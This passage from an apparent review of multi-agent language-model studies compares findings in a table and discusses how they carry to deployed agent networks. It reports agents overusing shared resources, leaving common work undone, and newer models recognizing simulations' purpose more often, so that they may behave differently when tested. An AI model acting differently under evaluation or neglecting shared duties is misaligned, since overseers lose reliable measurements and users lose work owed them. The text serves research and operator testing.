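| Piatti and colleagues | Untested; the resource always started full | Greedy newcomer; survival fell from 53% to 33% | Untested | Overuse rose by 22% |
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | Blank start and agreement on either letter | Holdouts; threshold from 2% to 67% | Untested | Untested, though lone agents with no history gave a baseline |
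| Paliskara and colleagues | Partly; teams did worse when patients' facts arrived in pieces | Untested | Only by accident, in the clinic | Large loss with the shared budget, little or none in the clinic for most models |

None of the four studies removed members on purpose. Riedl's number-guessing groups come closer to having a joint aim, but the experimenter gave it to them.

### From simulations to deployed networks

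How well these results carry over depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish networks that one organization governs, networks in which several organizations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The first two resemble the settings in *Worse Together*, where agents use realistic tools and share budgets, calendars and code. So its warning that agents may leave common work undone should carry over to them fairly well, though the size of the gaps varied with the model and the instructions.

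The naming game is more like an open environment, since strangers meet at random and no one is in charge. But each population consisted of copies of a single model, and Flint Ashery and colleagues leave mixed populations and realistic social networks to future work. The share of agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67% across four models, so it can't be used to predict how many could overturn one among deployed agents. Operators still have reason to test populations as well as single agents, because a bias that doesn't show in an agent's first choice can determine which convention a thousand copies adopt.

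Simulations may also become less representative as models improve and recognize them more often. An agent that recognizes a famous experiment may behave differently from one handling a customer's order. In an earlier pilot by the PIMMUR researchers, older models recognized a simulation's purpose 50.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for newer models in the full audit, though the two sets of studies differed.

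The three sources of confusion remain in deployed groups. On Moltbook, for example, a phrase that looked like shared culture may have come from the site's instruction file. An operator who suspects that a deployed group has acquired a goal can run the same controls on a copy of the group by deleting the suspect instruction, moving the task to an unfamiliar setting, and running each agent alone.
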